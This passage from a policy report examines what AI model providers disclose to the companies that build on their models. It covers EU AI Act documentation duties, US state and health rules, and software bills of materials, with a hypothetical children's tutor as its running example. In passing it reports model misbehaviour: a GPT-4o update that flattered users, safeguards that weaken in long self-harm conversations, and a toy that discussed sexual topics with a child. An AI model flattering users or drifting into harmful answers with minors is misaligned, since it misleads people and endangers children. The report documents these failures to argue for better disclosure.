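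### What a usage policy does

A usage policy mainly assigns responsibility. It lists the uses the provider forbids and what customers must do in sensitive settings, and it gives the provider grounds to suspend customers, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. It contains little about how the model behaves, so a company could follow every rule and still not know how often the model fails in a long conversation.

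The three leading providers have different rules on products for children. Google bans them, which rules out the tutor. OpenAI imposes a general duty to keep minors safe, while Anthropic requires a list of safeguards that includes content filtering.

Even Anthropic's rule specifies only the types of safeguard and lets the customer decide how strong they should be. In the invented example of the tutor, a filter that catches 90% of bad answers and one that catches 60% would both count as content filtering. To choose between them, the company would need to know what the model's bad answers look like, and it would have to go back to the card to find out. In the card, Anthropic encourages API developers to put safety instructions in their system prompts, and to add "robust mitigations" where users may be in distress. This is sound advice, but the card does not report how well the model performs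 when developers follow it.

Providers publish some figures on how they enforce their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that Anthropic releases the number of accounts it has banned, the appeals it has handled, its reports of child sexual abuse material, and case studies of people who tried to misuse Claude. These disclosures cover customers and users who broke the rules, so they would not include a deployer that followed the rules but whose users received bad answers.

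Release notes and developer guides have a different weakness, because they present changes as engineering matters. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a summary of that launch for software buyers, covers prices, limits and compatibility. It also mentions that, according to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6.2 changes how the API handles the top-level "instructions" field, and that OpenAI provides a migration guide. Developers can use this field for their standing instructions, so the tutoring company may well use it to tell the model that its user is a child. The change may be harmless, but a programmer could update the software correctly without realising that anyone ought to rerun the safety tests.

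### How open are providers overall?

Two reviews cover the whole industry. The better known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each recording whether the company has disclosed a particular fact about its flagship model. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind the model, its properties and tests, and its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

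The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Several indicators became harder to satisfy, and all four companies scored for the first time finished in the bottom half. But six returning companies also scored lower, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some of them had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, which is hard to attribute to the scoring changes.

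Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how that use affects society. A tutoring company can manage without the first two, but it would benefit from knowing about use and effects, including whether anyone else had used the model with children and what had happened.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat their tests, so a tutoring company could not run the provider's child-safety test on its own application. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test material. A model can do well on questions it has already seen, so a 99.9% pass rate in a system card may overstate how well the model does on new ones.

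IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to other businesses. This might mean that business customers get more information when they insist on it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) also suggests this, because developers interviewed for it tended to put off disclosures on social impact unless product adoption or regulation depended on them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models most agents run on, also have many business customers, and they finished in a middle group that averaged 36.

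The latest edition, from December 2025, is becoming dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer generations with longer system cards.

### What providers publish about incidents

The second review is more recent and covers what happens after release. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, examined 13 providers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Its researchers read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and assessed progress on four practices: sharing information on how people use the models, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.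 They divided these practices into 19 processes (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya asked whether providers monitor for incidents and violations, share summaries of what they find, and report systematically to a third party. They found that providers of hosted models monitored for policy violations, but saw little evidence that anyone shared summaries of the results.

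By 2026 the leading companies had made "significant" progress on usage information but only "moderate" progress on incidents. The rest of the field had made "limited" progress on incidents. Partnership on AI found that providers voluntarily report some security incidents, privately and publicly, but often overlook broader harms to users and society. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown. When they ask for feedback, they also prioritize security risks.

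This gap would directly affect a tutoring company. The company might well hear that an attacker had found a way to steal data through the model, but it probably would not hear that another firm's homework helper had started agreeing with children who wanted to keep secrets from their parents.

Providers are not solely to blame for this, because they can't publish failures that their customers never report to them. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that application makers hold much of the relevant data, and that privacy rules and fear of competitors can stop them from sharing it. Nobody has agreed who should report what, which leads to what Pratt and Tanjaya call "finger-pointing".

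### The case for the providers

Providers already publish a great deal, some of it unflattering. Anthropic reported the 60% figure for long conversations about self-harm and plainly described the bad answers. The AI Agent Index showed that deployers have a weaker record of disclosure. Providers also have good reason to withhold some details, because an exact list of the prompts that defeat a safeguard would help people who want to defeat it.

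Deployers can also get information that providers don't publish. A bank or hospital group with a large contract can ask the provider's staff questions, and EU law entitles companies that build on a model to technical documentation. The Code of Practice provides a standard form for it. Partnership on AI observes that providers increasingly share information in private, but its summary covers private disclosure in general and does not show how much reaches deployers. A small tutoring company is less likely than a large customer to have the staff to ask for information or to spend enough to get an answer.

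The providers' best argument is that they cannot test every application, and this explains some of the gaps in the table. For example, no provider could know how well the tutor's own filter works. But Anthropic already runs the same conversations with and without its claude.ai instruction, and it offers developers an instruction for child safety. It could run the conversations a third time with that instruction without knowing anything about the tutor. This would give every company that builds for children a figure closer to its own case than either of the two in the card.

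## What does the law oblige providers to tell deployers?

In the EU, a company that builds on a foundation model has a legal right to information from the model's provider, even if the provider publishes nothing. This right comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The information mostly covers what the model is and how to connect to it. A provider can supply everything on the standard list without revealing how often or in what ways the model fails.

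The United States has no general law on what providers must tell deployers. A few states and one federal health agency have written narrower rules, and in 2026 Colorado and the health agency cut theirs back.

### One file for builders and another for regulators

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, a provider must supply documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. According to Recital 101, part of the preamble that explains the law's aims, these companies need a "good understanding" of the model and its capabilities, both to integrate it and to meet their own duties under the Act.

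The right belongs to "downstream providers", so the tutoring company has it but the school that buys the tutor does not. The company may not be allowed to share everything it receives with the school, because recipients must respect the model provider's trade secrets and other confidential information.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum information a provider must supply. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, the usage policy, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain the technical means of integrating the model and give some information about the training and testing data. This resembles a specification sheet for a component. The tutoring company could use it to connect the model to its software, but would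 learn little about how the model responds to children.

Providers must also keep a fuller file for regulators, described in Annex XI. It adds the model's design choices, its training methods, and the computing power and energy used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request items from the file for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. For the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", the file must also include evaluation results. Regulators can therefore demand test results that the companies building on those models have no matching right to see.

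### What the standard form leaves out

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its Transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) combines the two annexes into one Model Documentation Form. Tick boxes beside each item show whether it is for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Providers should give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, but authorities have to request theirs.

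| Subject | What downstream providers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the provider and model, versions, release dates, any earlier model it was adapted from | Proof that the model is authentic |
| Design | Architecture (about 20 words), approximate size, types and limits of input and output | Key design specifications and the reasons for them, exact size |
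| Use | Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of system, integration instructions, required hardware and software | Nothing further |
| Access | Ways of obtaining the model, type of licence, any extra material such as code | List of the channels used in the EU, the licence itself |
| Training process | Nothing | Main stages, what the model is designed to optimise for, reasons for key choices |
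| Data | Type, origin and methods of cleaning | How the provider obtained it, amount, subjects and languages covered, checks for illegal content and bias |
| Computing power and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation, energy |

The form has no field, in either column, for safety test results, failure rates or known weaknesses. The closest items for a builder cover use, but a provider can complete them by listing what the model is for, without saying what it is bad at. The data section covers the kind of material the provider used for testing, but not the scores. The checks for illegal content and bias concern the training data, not the model's answers, and only authorities can request them.

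Two of the items that go only to authorities would have been useful to builders in cases already described. One is the description of what the model is designed to optimise for, which is the natural place to record a reward signal like the one behind OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. The other is the languages covered by the data, which would give a company selling its tutor in Spanish at least a hint about where to test harder.

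A completed form would therefore tell the tutoring company less about safety than Anthropic's published system card. The form is more useful when a provider publishes little or nothing, because it guarantees the basic facts in a standard layout. A short form can't reasonably hold hundreds of pages of tests, but it could include a field for known weaknesses, as brief as the 20 words recommended for the architecture. A sentence there on long conversations would have been more useful to a toymaker than a description of the architecture.

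Signatories must update the documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep old copies for ten years after release. The form does not cover behaviour, so an update that made a model flatter users more might change only the version name in the builder's copy.

### The right to ask for more

Builders can also request information that is not on the form. Under the Code, a signatory must publish a contact for such requests and answer them within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. These requests are the best legal way to get failure rates. The tutoring company could ask how the model performed in hundred-message conversations, or whether the provider has tested its own child-safety instruction.

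The right covers only information necessary for the builder to have a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" as they bear on the product, and to comply with the AI Act. A provider could argue that a builder with few duties under the Act needs little. It can also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and it might try to put detailed test results in that category. The Code does not require a provider to run new tests, so "we have not measured that" would be an acceptable answer, though it would still be useful for the builder to have in writing.

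A company also has to know what to ask. FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, could have requested figures on long conversations only if it already suspected that long conversations were a problem.

Fourteen days is quick for a legal department, but a provider can release and withdraw a model update in less time. OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. A customer that noticed the change and wrote to OpenAI that day could have waited until 8 May for an answer under this rule, more than a week after OpenAI had restored the old version.

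The 14-day deadline binds only providers that sign the Code, and the Act itself contains no such deadline. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet the Act's conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption makes some sense because anyone who downloads the weights can examine and test the model directly, but a small company may not have the staff to do so.

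A deployer that changes a model can take on duties of its own. If the tutoring company fine-tunes a model on its fractions lessons, it may become the provider of the modified model under the law. Under Oliver and Bommasani's chapter, the company would then have to document only the modification.

### A bank tries to collect the evidence

The shortage of information matters most for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The builder of such a system must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The builder remains responsible for the whole system even if it uses another company's model.

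Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through these requirements with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their example was a recruitment system that uses an outside model to read CVs and to score and shortlist applicants. They broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for the system's builder.

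One of the questions is whether the builder has identified events at an outside supplier that could cause errors, such as model updates or changes in output behaviour. Another is about risks from updates that the builder does not control. A bank using a commercial model could partly answer these by tracking versions and watching for unusual scores, but it would need the provider to tell it what had changed inside the model.

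Punzi and colleagues conclude that builders who rely on closed models lack information they need to prove compliance. Annex XII gives them only a high-level description, and the Code largely keeps to that level of detail. Providers have the technical knowledge, the testing resources and most of the bargaining power. The people affected also lose out. For example, an employer that does not understand its hiring system will struggle to explain a rejection to an applicant.

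Punzi and colleagues make a legal argument about a simplified system. They did not send the 488 questions to a provider and count the answers, and a bank has an obvious interest in getting more from its suppliers. The bank could also produce some of the evidence itself, for example by submitting matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Still, the comparison with the form supports their conclusion, and in one respect the position is worse than they describe, because the form has no field for the "known limitations" that they say the Code encourages providers to record.

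They argue that builders could meet their obligations if given the more detailed information in Annex XI, but this would solve only part of the problem. The information would help the bank explain how the provider designed and trained the model. But for models without systemic risk, the authorities' columns of the form contain no failure rates either. A bank needs to know how the model scores applicants, and a tutoring company needs to know how it answers children. Neither can work that out from a description of the training process.

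### Contracts under Article 25(4)

For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which would help small companies that can't afford to negotiate with a large provider. According to Punzi and colleagues, it had not yet done so, but others, including the Society for Computers and Law, have drafted sample clauses.

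The tutoring company could use Article 25(4) only if its product counts as high-risk. A tutor that grades children's work and uses the grades to decide what they study next probably would, but one that only explains fractions may not.

The supply chain can also keep safety information from reaching deployers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the basic difficulty to Article 25(4), which refers only to agreements between the high-risk system's builder and each of its suppliers. A company that gets a model through a cloud reseller may have no contract with the model's provider, and the provider may not know that the company exists. The difficulty grows with AI agents that combine several models and call outside services as they run.

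Schnurr proposes sending information along the existing contracts. The tutoring company would ask its reseller, which would ask the provider and pass the answer back. This is more practical than expecting every builder to find and contract with every supplier, but each link adds delay. Article 25(4) also mostly does not specify what the provider would owe the reseller, so a provider that had promised the reseller nothing could decline to answer.

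Schnurr would also limit the duty in ways that favour providers. A provider would have to answer only requests tied to a specific legal obligation of the builder. It could avoid the duty entirely by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it marketed its product for such uses or knew of and accepted them. Some limit is reasonable, since a provider with many thousands of customers can't answer unlimited questions. But toymakers have advertised Gemini despite Google's ban on products for children. If a similar clause lets providers escape the duty, builders may keep using the model without getting help. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, but bear no responsibility for its contents.

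None of this is urgent for suppliers, because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It delayed the requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The requirements behind the bank's 488 questions are among those postponed. Article 25(4) is meant to help builders meet these requirements, so it will have little practical force until they apply, but the duty to supply the Annex XII information already applies.

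### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler contrasts the requests with the earlier "very cooperative" supervision and takes them as a sign that the Office expects the documentation to be ready. The answers go to the Office, so builders would benefit only indirectly, if the prospect of inspection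 makes providers keep better records.

Builders can also use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a model provider that they believe has broken Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to supply information. The complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the case. It may write in any official EU language. A school could not use this channel, because it does not build the system.

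The channel is confidential but not anonymous, which may put off a company whose whole product runs on one provider's model. If the complaint is about an unanswered request, the provider could probably guess who sent it. The Commission runs a separate anonymous tool for whistleblowers, but only for individuals who work with providers or deployers, and only for violations that could endanger rights, health or public trust.

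A complaint would also need a clear breach. If a provider had filled in the whole form but left out its failure rates, the tutoring company could not cite an empty field as the breach. It would have a stronger case if it had asked a specific question about the model's limitations and received no answer. The most useful step for a small company is probably to send such a question early and keep a copy.

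### Who receives the information under US rules?

American lawmakers have mostly chosen other recipients. The table compares their rules with the EU's, as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What must be disclosed | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XII | Basic facts about the model | Companies building on it | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Annex XI | The fuller technical file | Authorities, on request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
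| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Documentation of tools used in important decisions | Deployers | Due on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and a report on each new frontier model | The public | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans for frontier models | The public | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal health IT rule | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Users of certified health software | Ends on 28 December 2026 |

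Colorado comes closest to imposing a general duty to inform deployers. Its original AI Act of 2024 would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, training data, limitations and known risks of discrimination. Developers would also have had to tell deployers and the state's attorney general about discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. They would therefore have had a duty to warn existing customers about newly found faults, but only those involving discrimination.

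Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The new law applies to tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Tech Jack Solutions lists "developer-to-deployer technical documentation" among the law's requirements, and Lowenstein Sandler mentions intended uses, limitations and risk mitigation. The EU's form omits limitations. But the Colorado law probably would not cover a homework tutor, and a deployer that never received its documents would have to rely on the attorney general. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that only that office can enforce the law, with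 penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

California and New York regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change one, covering matters such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and both laws require companies to report serious safety incidents to state officials. Deployers can read what the companies publish, like anyone else. But an AI tutor that encourages a child to keep secrets from her parents falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so these laws do little to reveal such failures.

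### The health rule and its repeal

The American rule with the most useful contents for deployers covered hospital software. In December 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set transparency requirements for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores, in the electronic records systems it certifies. According to HHS (2023), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

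From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each tool. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its data, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain and monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label. According to Healthcare Dive, it was for a limited set of identified users, not the public.

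This list contains the main things missing from the EU's form. A hospital routinely received information on performance, known risks and maintenance plans. The comparison is imperfect because a sepsis alert, like a smile detector, does only one job. But a provider could report performance for a few common uses, such as tutoring children.

HHS proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. On 26 October 2026 it finalised the removal of the source attributes, although it removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

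Nonalgorithmic lists the reasons given in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and a federal rule against discrimination. HHS expects the whole package, of which the source attributes are one part, to save $1.55 billion.

The first reason is a fair criticism of the rule as a bedside aid, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about a tool's training data. But most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software. These staff would read a card before buying a tool and again when something went wrong, so counting how often clinicians opened it would miss most of its value. Similarly, information about a foundation model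 is more useful to the person at the tutoring company who sets the filter than to the child or the teacher.

The other agencies leave gaps too. Many of the tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, and Nonalgorithmic describes the discrimination rule as the only federal minimum left for those tools. From 28 December 2026, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract, and ask again whenever the developer updates the model.

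## What have software bills of materials achieved, and can they work for AI?

Companies that write ordinary software also depend on components made by others, and have been trying to track them for longer than AI companies have. Their main tool is the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation with good SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that component. In December 2021, a flaw in a component called Log4j showed why such lists would be useful and how little organisations were using them.

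### Log4j and the search for a hidden component

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and programmers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a new feature for storing and retrieving data. The feature unintentionally let attackers run their own code on a computer if they could get a program there to log a particular message.

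The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, describes what happened next. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. News of the flaw leaked on 9 December, and the next day Apache released a corrected version, 2.15.0, and published the flaw's identifier, CVE-2021-44228. Five days after the leak, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers kept finding more flaws, so Apache released versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 by the end of the month.

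Finding Log4j was often harder than replacing it. Apache does not know who uses the component, and many users did not know they had it because it sat inside another component of a product they had bought. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, compiled a public list of vulnerable products with help from researchers and vendors. The board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though many organisations did not collect data on it. The board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

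An SBOM is meant to replace that search with a lookup. Take a hospital whose scheduling program contains a reporting tool, which in turn contains Log4j 2.14:

1. The program's maker supplies an SBOM that lists the reporting tool and, beneath it, Log4j 2.14.
2. Apache publishes the flaw under its CVE number, with the versions that have it.
3. The hospital's security software compares the list with the published flaw and flags the scheduling program.
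4. The program's maker sends a security advisory explaining whether the flaw affects the program and when a fix will arrive.

A program can contain Log4j without using the faulty feature, so the advisory can spare the hospital an emergency repair it doesn't need.

Each step can fail, and the failures compound. Imagine that 200 of the hospital's programs contain Log4j, that 60% come with an SBOM, that 70% of those lists go deep enough to include Log4j, and that the security software can match 80% of the entries. The lookup then finds

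200 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 67

programs, and staff have to hunt for the other 133 by hand.

In 2021, organisations seem hardly to have used SBOMs to find the vulnerable software. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them for this, according to the journalist Friedman (2022), in *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make ‘SBOM’ functional*. FedScoop adds that some organisations had no SBOMs because nobody had standardised the data formats.

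### What an SBOM has to contain

A US Commerce Department agency published the first "minimum elements" for a software bill of materials (SBOM) five months before the Log4j flaw became public. They included seven data fields: the component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers, and dependencies on other components, plus who wrote the SBOM and when.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with partners in 13 other countries, replaced that document in July 2026. Its 17 fields include new ones for the component's licence, a digital signature from the list's author, and a "hash" of each component. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The new document also extends the list from top-level components to everything beneath them, where Log4j often went unnoticed. Like its predecessor,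 it sets expectations but has no legal force of its own.

The rules for keeping and sharing SBOMs would be at least as useful for AI as their data fields. Each new version or update of a piece of software should have its own SBOM, and the author should issue a revised one after finding an error. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's customers would have had a new record for each change it made to ChatGPT in April 2025.

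The list must also be in a format that software can process, because organisations use too many components for staff to check by hand. Today, a tutoring company that wants to compare two versions of a model has to read two long system cards.

Finally, an author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 version asked authors to identify "known unknowns" but did not ask them to separate the two. A supplier that doesn't know where a component came from has a gap in its own records, whereas a supplier that is withholding the answer could still provide it. CISA wants authors to have a process for answering questions about security information they have withheld, and lets recipients treat a list as incomplete if essential data is missing. AI providers' documents rarely distinguish unknown information from withheld information. When a system card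 has no results for Spanish, a deployer can't tell whether the provider never ran the test or ran it and withheld the results.

### Many lists, few readers

Most organisations that take part in surveys have started using SBOMs. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, found that 78% of the 334 organisations surveyed at the end of 2025 had begun. But 44% were still running pilots or limited programmes, and only 9% had a mature, fully automated system.

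Adoption of SBOMs has been slower than companies expected. In an early Linux Foundation survey, 47% of organisations were producing or using SBOMs, and 78% expected to do so in 2022. Three years later, an ENISA survey reached 78% only when it included organisations running pilots. The two surveys covered different organisations, so the comparison is rough.

Producing an SBOM is also much more common than receiving or using one. When ENISA asked how often organisations received an SBOM with commercial software they had bought, 39% answered "never", another 39% "rarely", and 2% "always". Only 7% said they had closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them.

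The lists that suppliers do provide are often poor. Nearly half of the organisations (45%) said that no more than a quarter of their suppliers met their requirements. When ENISA asked about the main faults in suppliers' lists, 27% of respondents chose incompleteness and 17% chose inaccurate identifiers. The lists are useful only if organisations can match the components to known vulnerabilities, and more than half had serious trouble doing so.

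These figures reflect what organisations think of SBOMs, not checks of SBOMs against the software they describe. CISA suggests doing such checks with tools that analyse finished programs, but its minimum elements do not cover accuracy or completeness. ENISA's sample probably also makes industry practice look better than it is, since 65% of respondents were large organisations and more than 80% were companies directly affected by a new EU law.

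Surveys by companies that sell tools for this work give mixed evidence on adoption. *Cloudsmith survey finds SBOM gaps before cyber law* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 25% of engineering teams automatically generate and verify an SBOM for each software build. In a Sonatype survey covered by BetaNews' *Supply chain worries drive adoption of SBOMs*, 60% of companies required their business partners to maintain one. In ENISA's survey, only 10% made SBOMs mandatory in supplier contracts, though another 37% included them case by case. Some of the difference may be because a company can require its partners to "maintain" an SBOM without ever receiving it.

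### Why companies started making them

Government pressure has probably done more than customer demand to promote the adoption of SBOMs. President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity called for companies that sell software to the US government to supply SBOMs. FOSSA, which sells software for managing open-source components, reports that more than 80% of respondents to one survey knew about the order and 77% were considering changes because of it.

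The US government has since eased its pressure on software suppliers to provide SBOMs. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers that they followed secure development practices, and allowed agencies to request SBOMs as well. The office withdrew that policy in January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05 and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Medical devices are the main exception. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to include an SBOM when they apply to sell a new device.

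The strongest push for SBOMs now comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software. In ENISA's survey, 43% of organisations said the Act had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools. Every manufacturer will have to keep an up-to-date, machine-readable SBOM for each product. It needs to cover only top-level components, so it could omit a component two layers down, such as Log4j. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Customers have no right to see it, or the fuller technical file required by the AI Act.

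The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to send information back up the supply chain. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too, where appropriate. Few laws come closer to requiring the incident reports that a model provider would need from deployers.

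This duty, like most of the Act, does not apply until 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Because these reports go to the authorities, the component's maker may not hear about the problem directly.

The Act covers connected toys, so a company like FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, would have to follow it to sell in the EU. But the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. FoloToy would therefore have to tell a component's maker if it found that a hacker could take over the bear through a fault in that component, but it probably would not have to tell the model's maker if it found that the model discussed sexual topics with a child who had simply kept talking.

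### The G7's list for AI

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", sorted into seven clusters. These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM, since an AI system is also software.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The application's parts, how data moves between them, its intended area of use |
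| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, training methods, licence, capabilities and known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections such as input and output filters, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack, speed, reliability |

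Unlike the EU's Model Documentation Form, the list has a place for known weaknesses. A toymaker could have learned from that entry that a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations. But weaknesses share a single "model description" element with capabilities and ancestry, and the guidance doesn't specify how to measure or express them, so a provider could fill in the element with one vague sentence. The performance cluster is about security and operations, so it wouldn't prompt anyone to report how a model answers children.

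CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* reports the views of three specialists who welcomed the guidance but had criticisms. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats thought it covered 80 to 90% of what was needed but did not adequately cover what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried that organisations might find it hard to put into practice. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, objected to the word "minimum" in the title because nothing on the list is mandatory.

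Friedman developed this criticism a month later with a colleague at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) describe some of the G7's elements, including "security controls", as too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They would start with a smaller set of facts about each model and dataset, such as its name, version, supplier, licence and a hash or similar check. They would also keep fields for the origin of training data, even though the largest providers often treat it as a trade secret. Providers that withheld this information would have to mark it as missing, which might embarrass some into disclosing more.

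The troubles with ordinary SBOMs suggest that a short list is more likely to work, but it would leave out some of the entries a tutoring company would most like to have. Friedman and Leiserson would add intended uses, unsuitable uses and guardrails only once the industry has agreed on a vocabulary for them. Until then, their list would link to documents such as the model card, so the company would still have to read hundreds of pages.

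The plan for getting companies to adopt the lists is more immediately useful. Governments and large customers would first require AI vendors to know what their products contain and to answer questions when a new risk appears. A toymaker under such a contract would at least have to know which model was in its toy. Once there was agreement on what a standard list should contain, vendors would also have to provide one.

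### Tracing a model's ancestors

AI models also depend on earlier models, because developers train new models on text generated by older ones and use older models to filter data or grade answers. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced these dependencies by hand for 15 model families, using the developers' technical reports and papers. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets, benchmarks and other sources, some of them nine steps away from the finished model.

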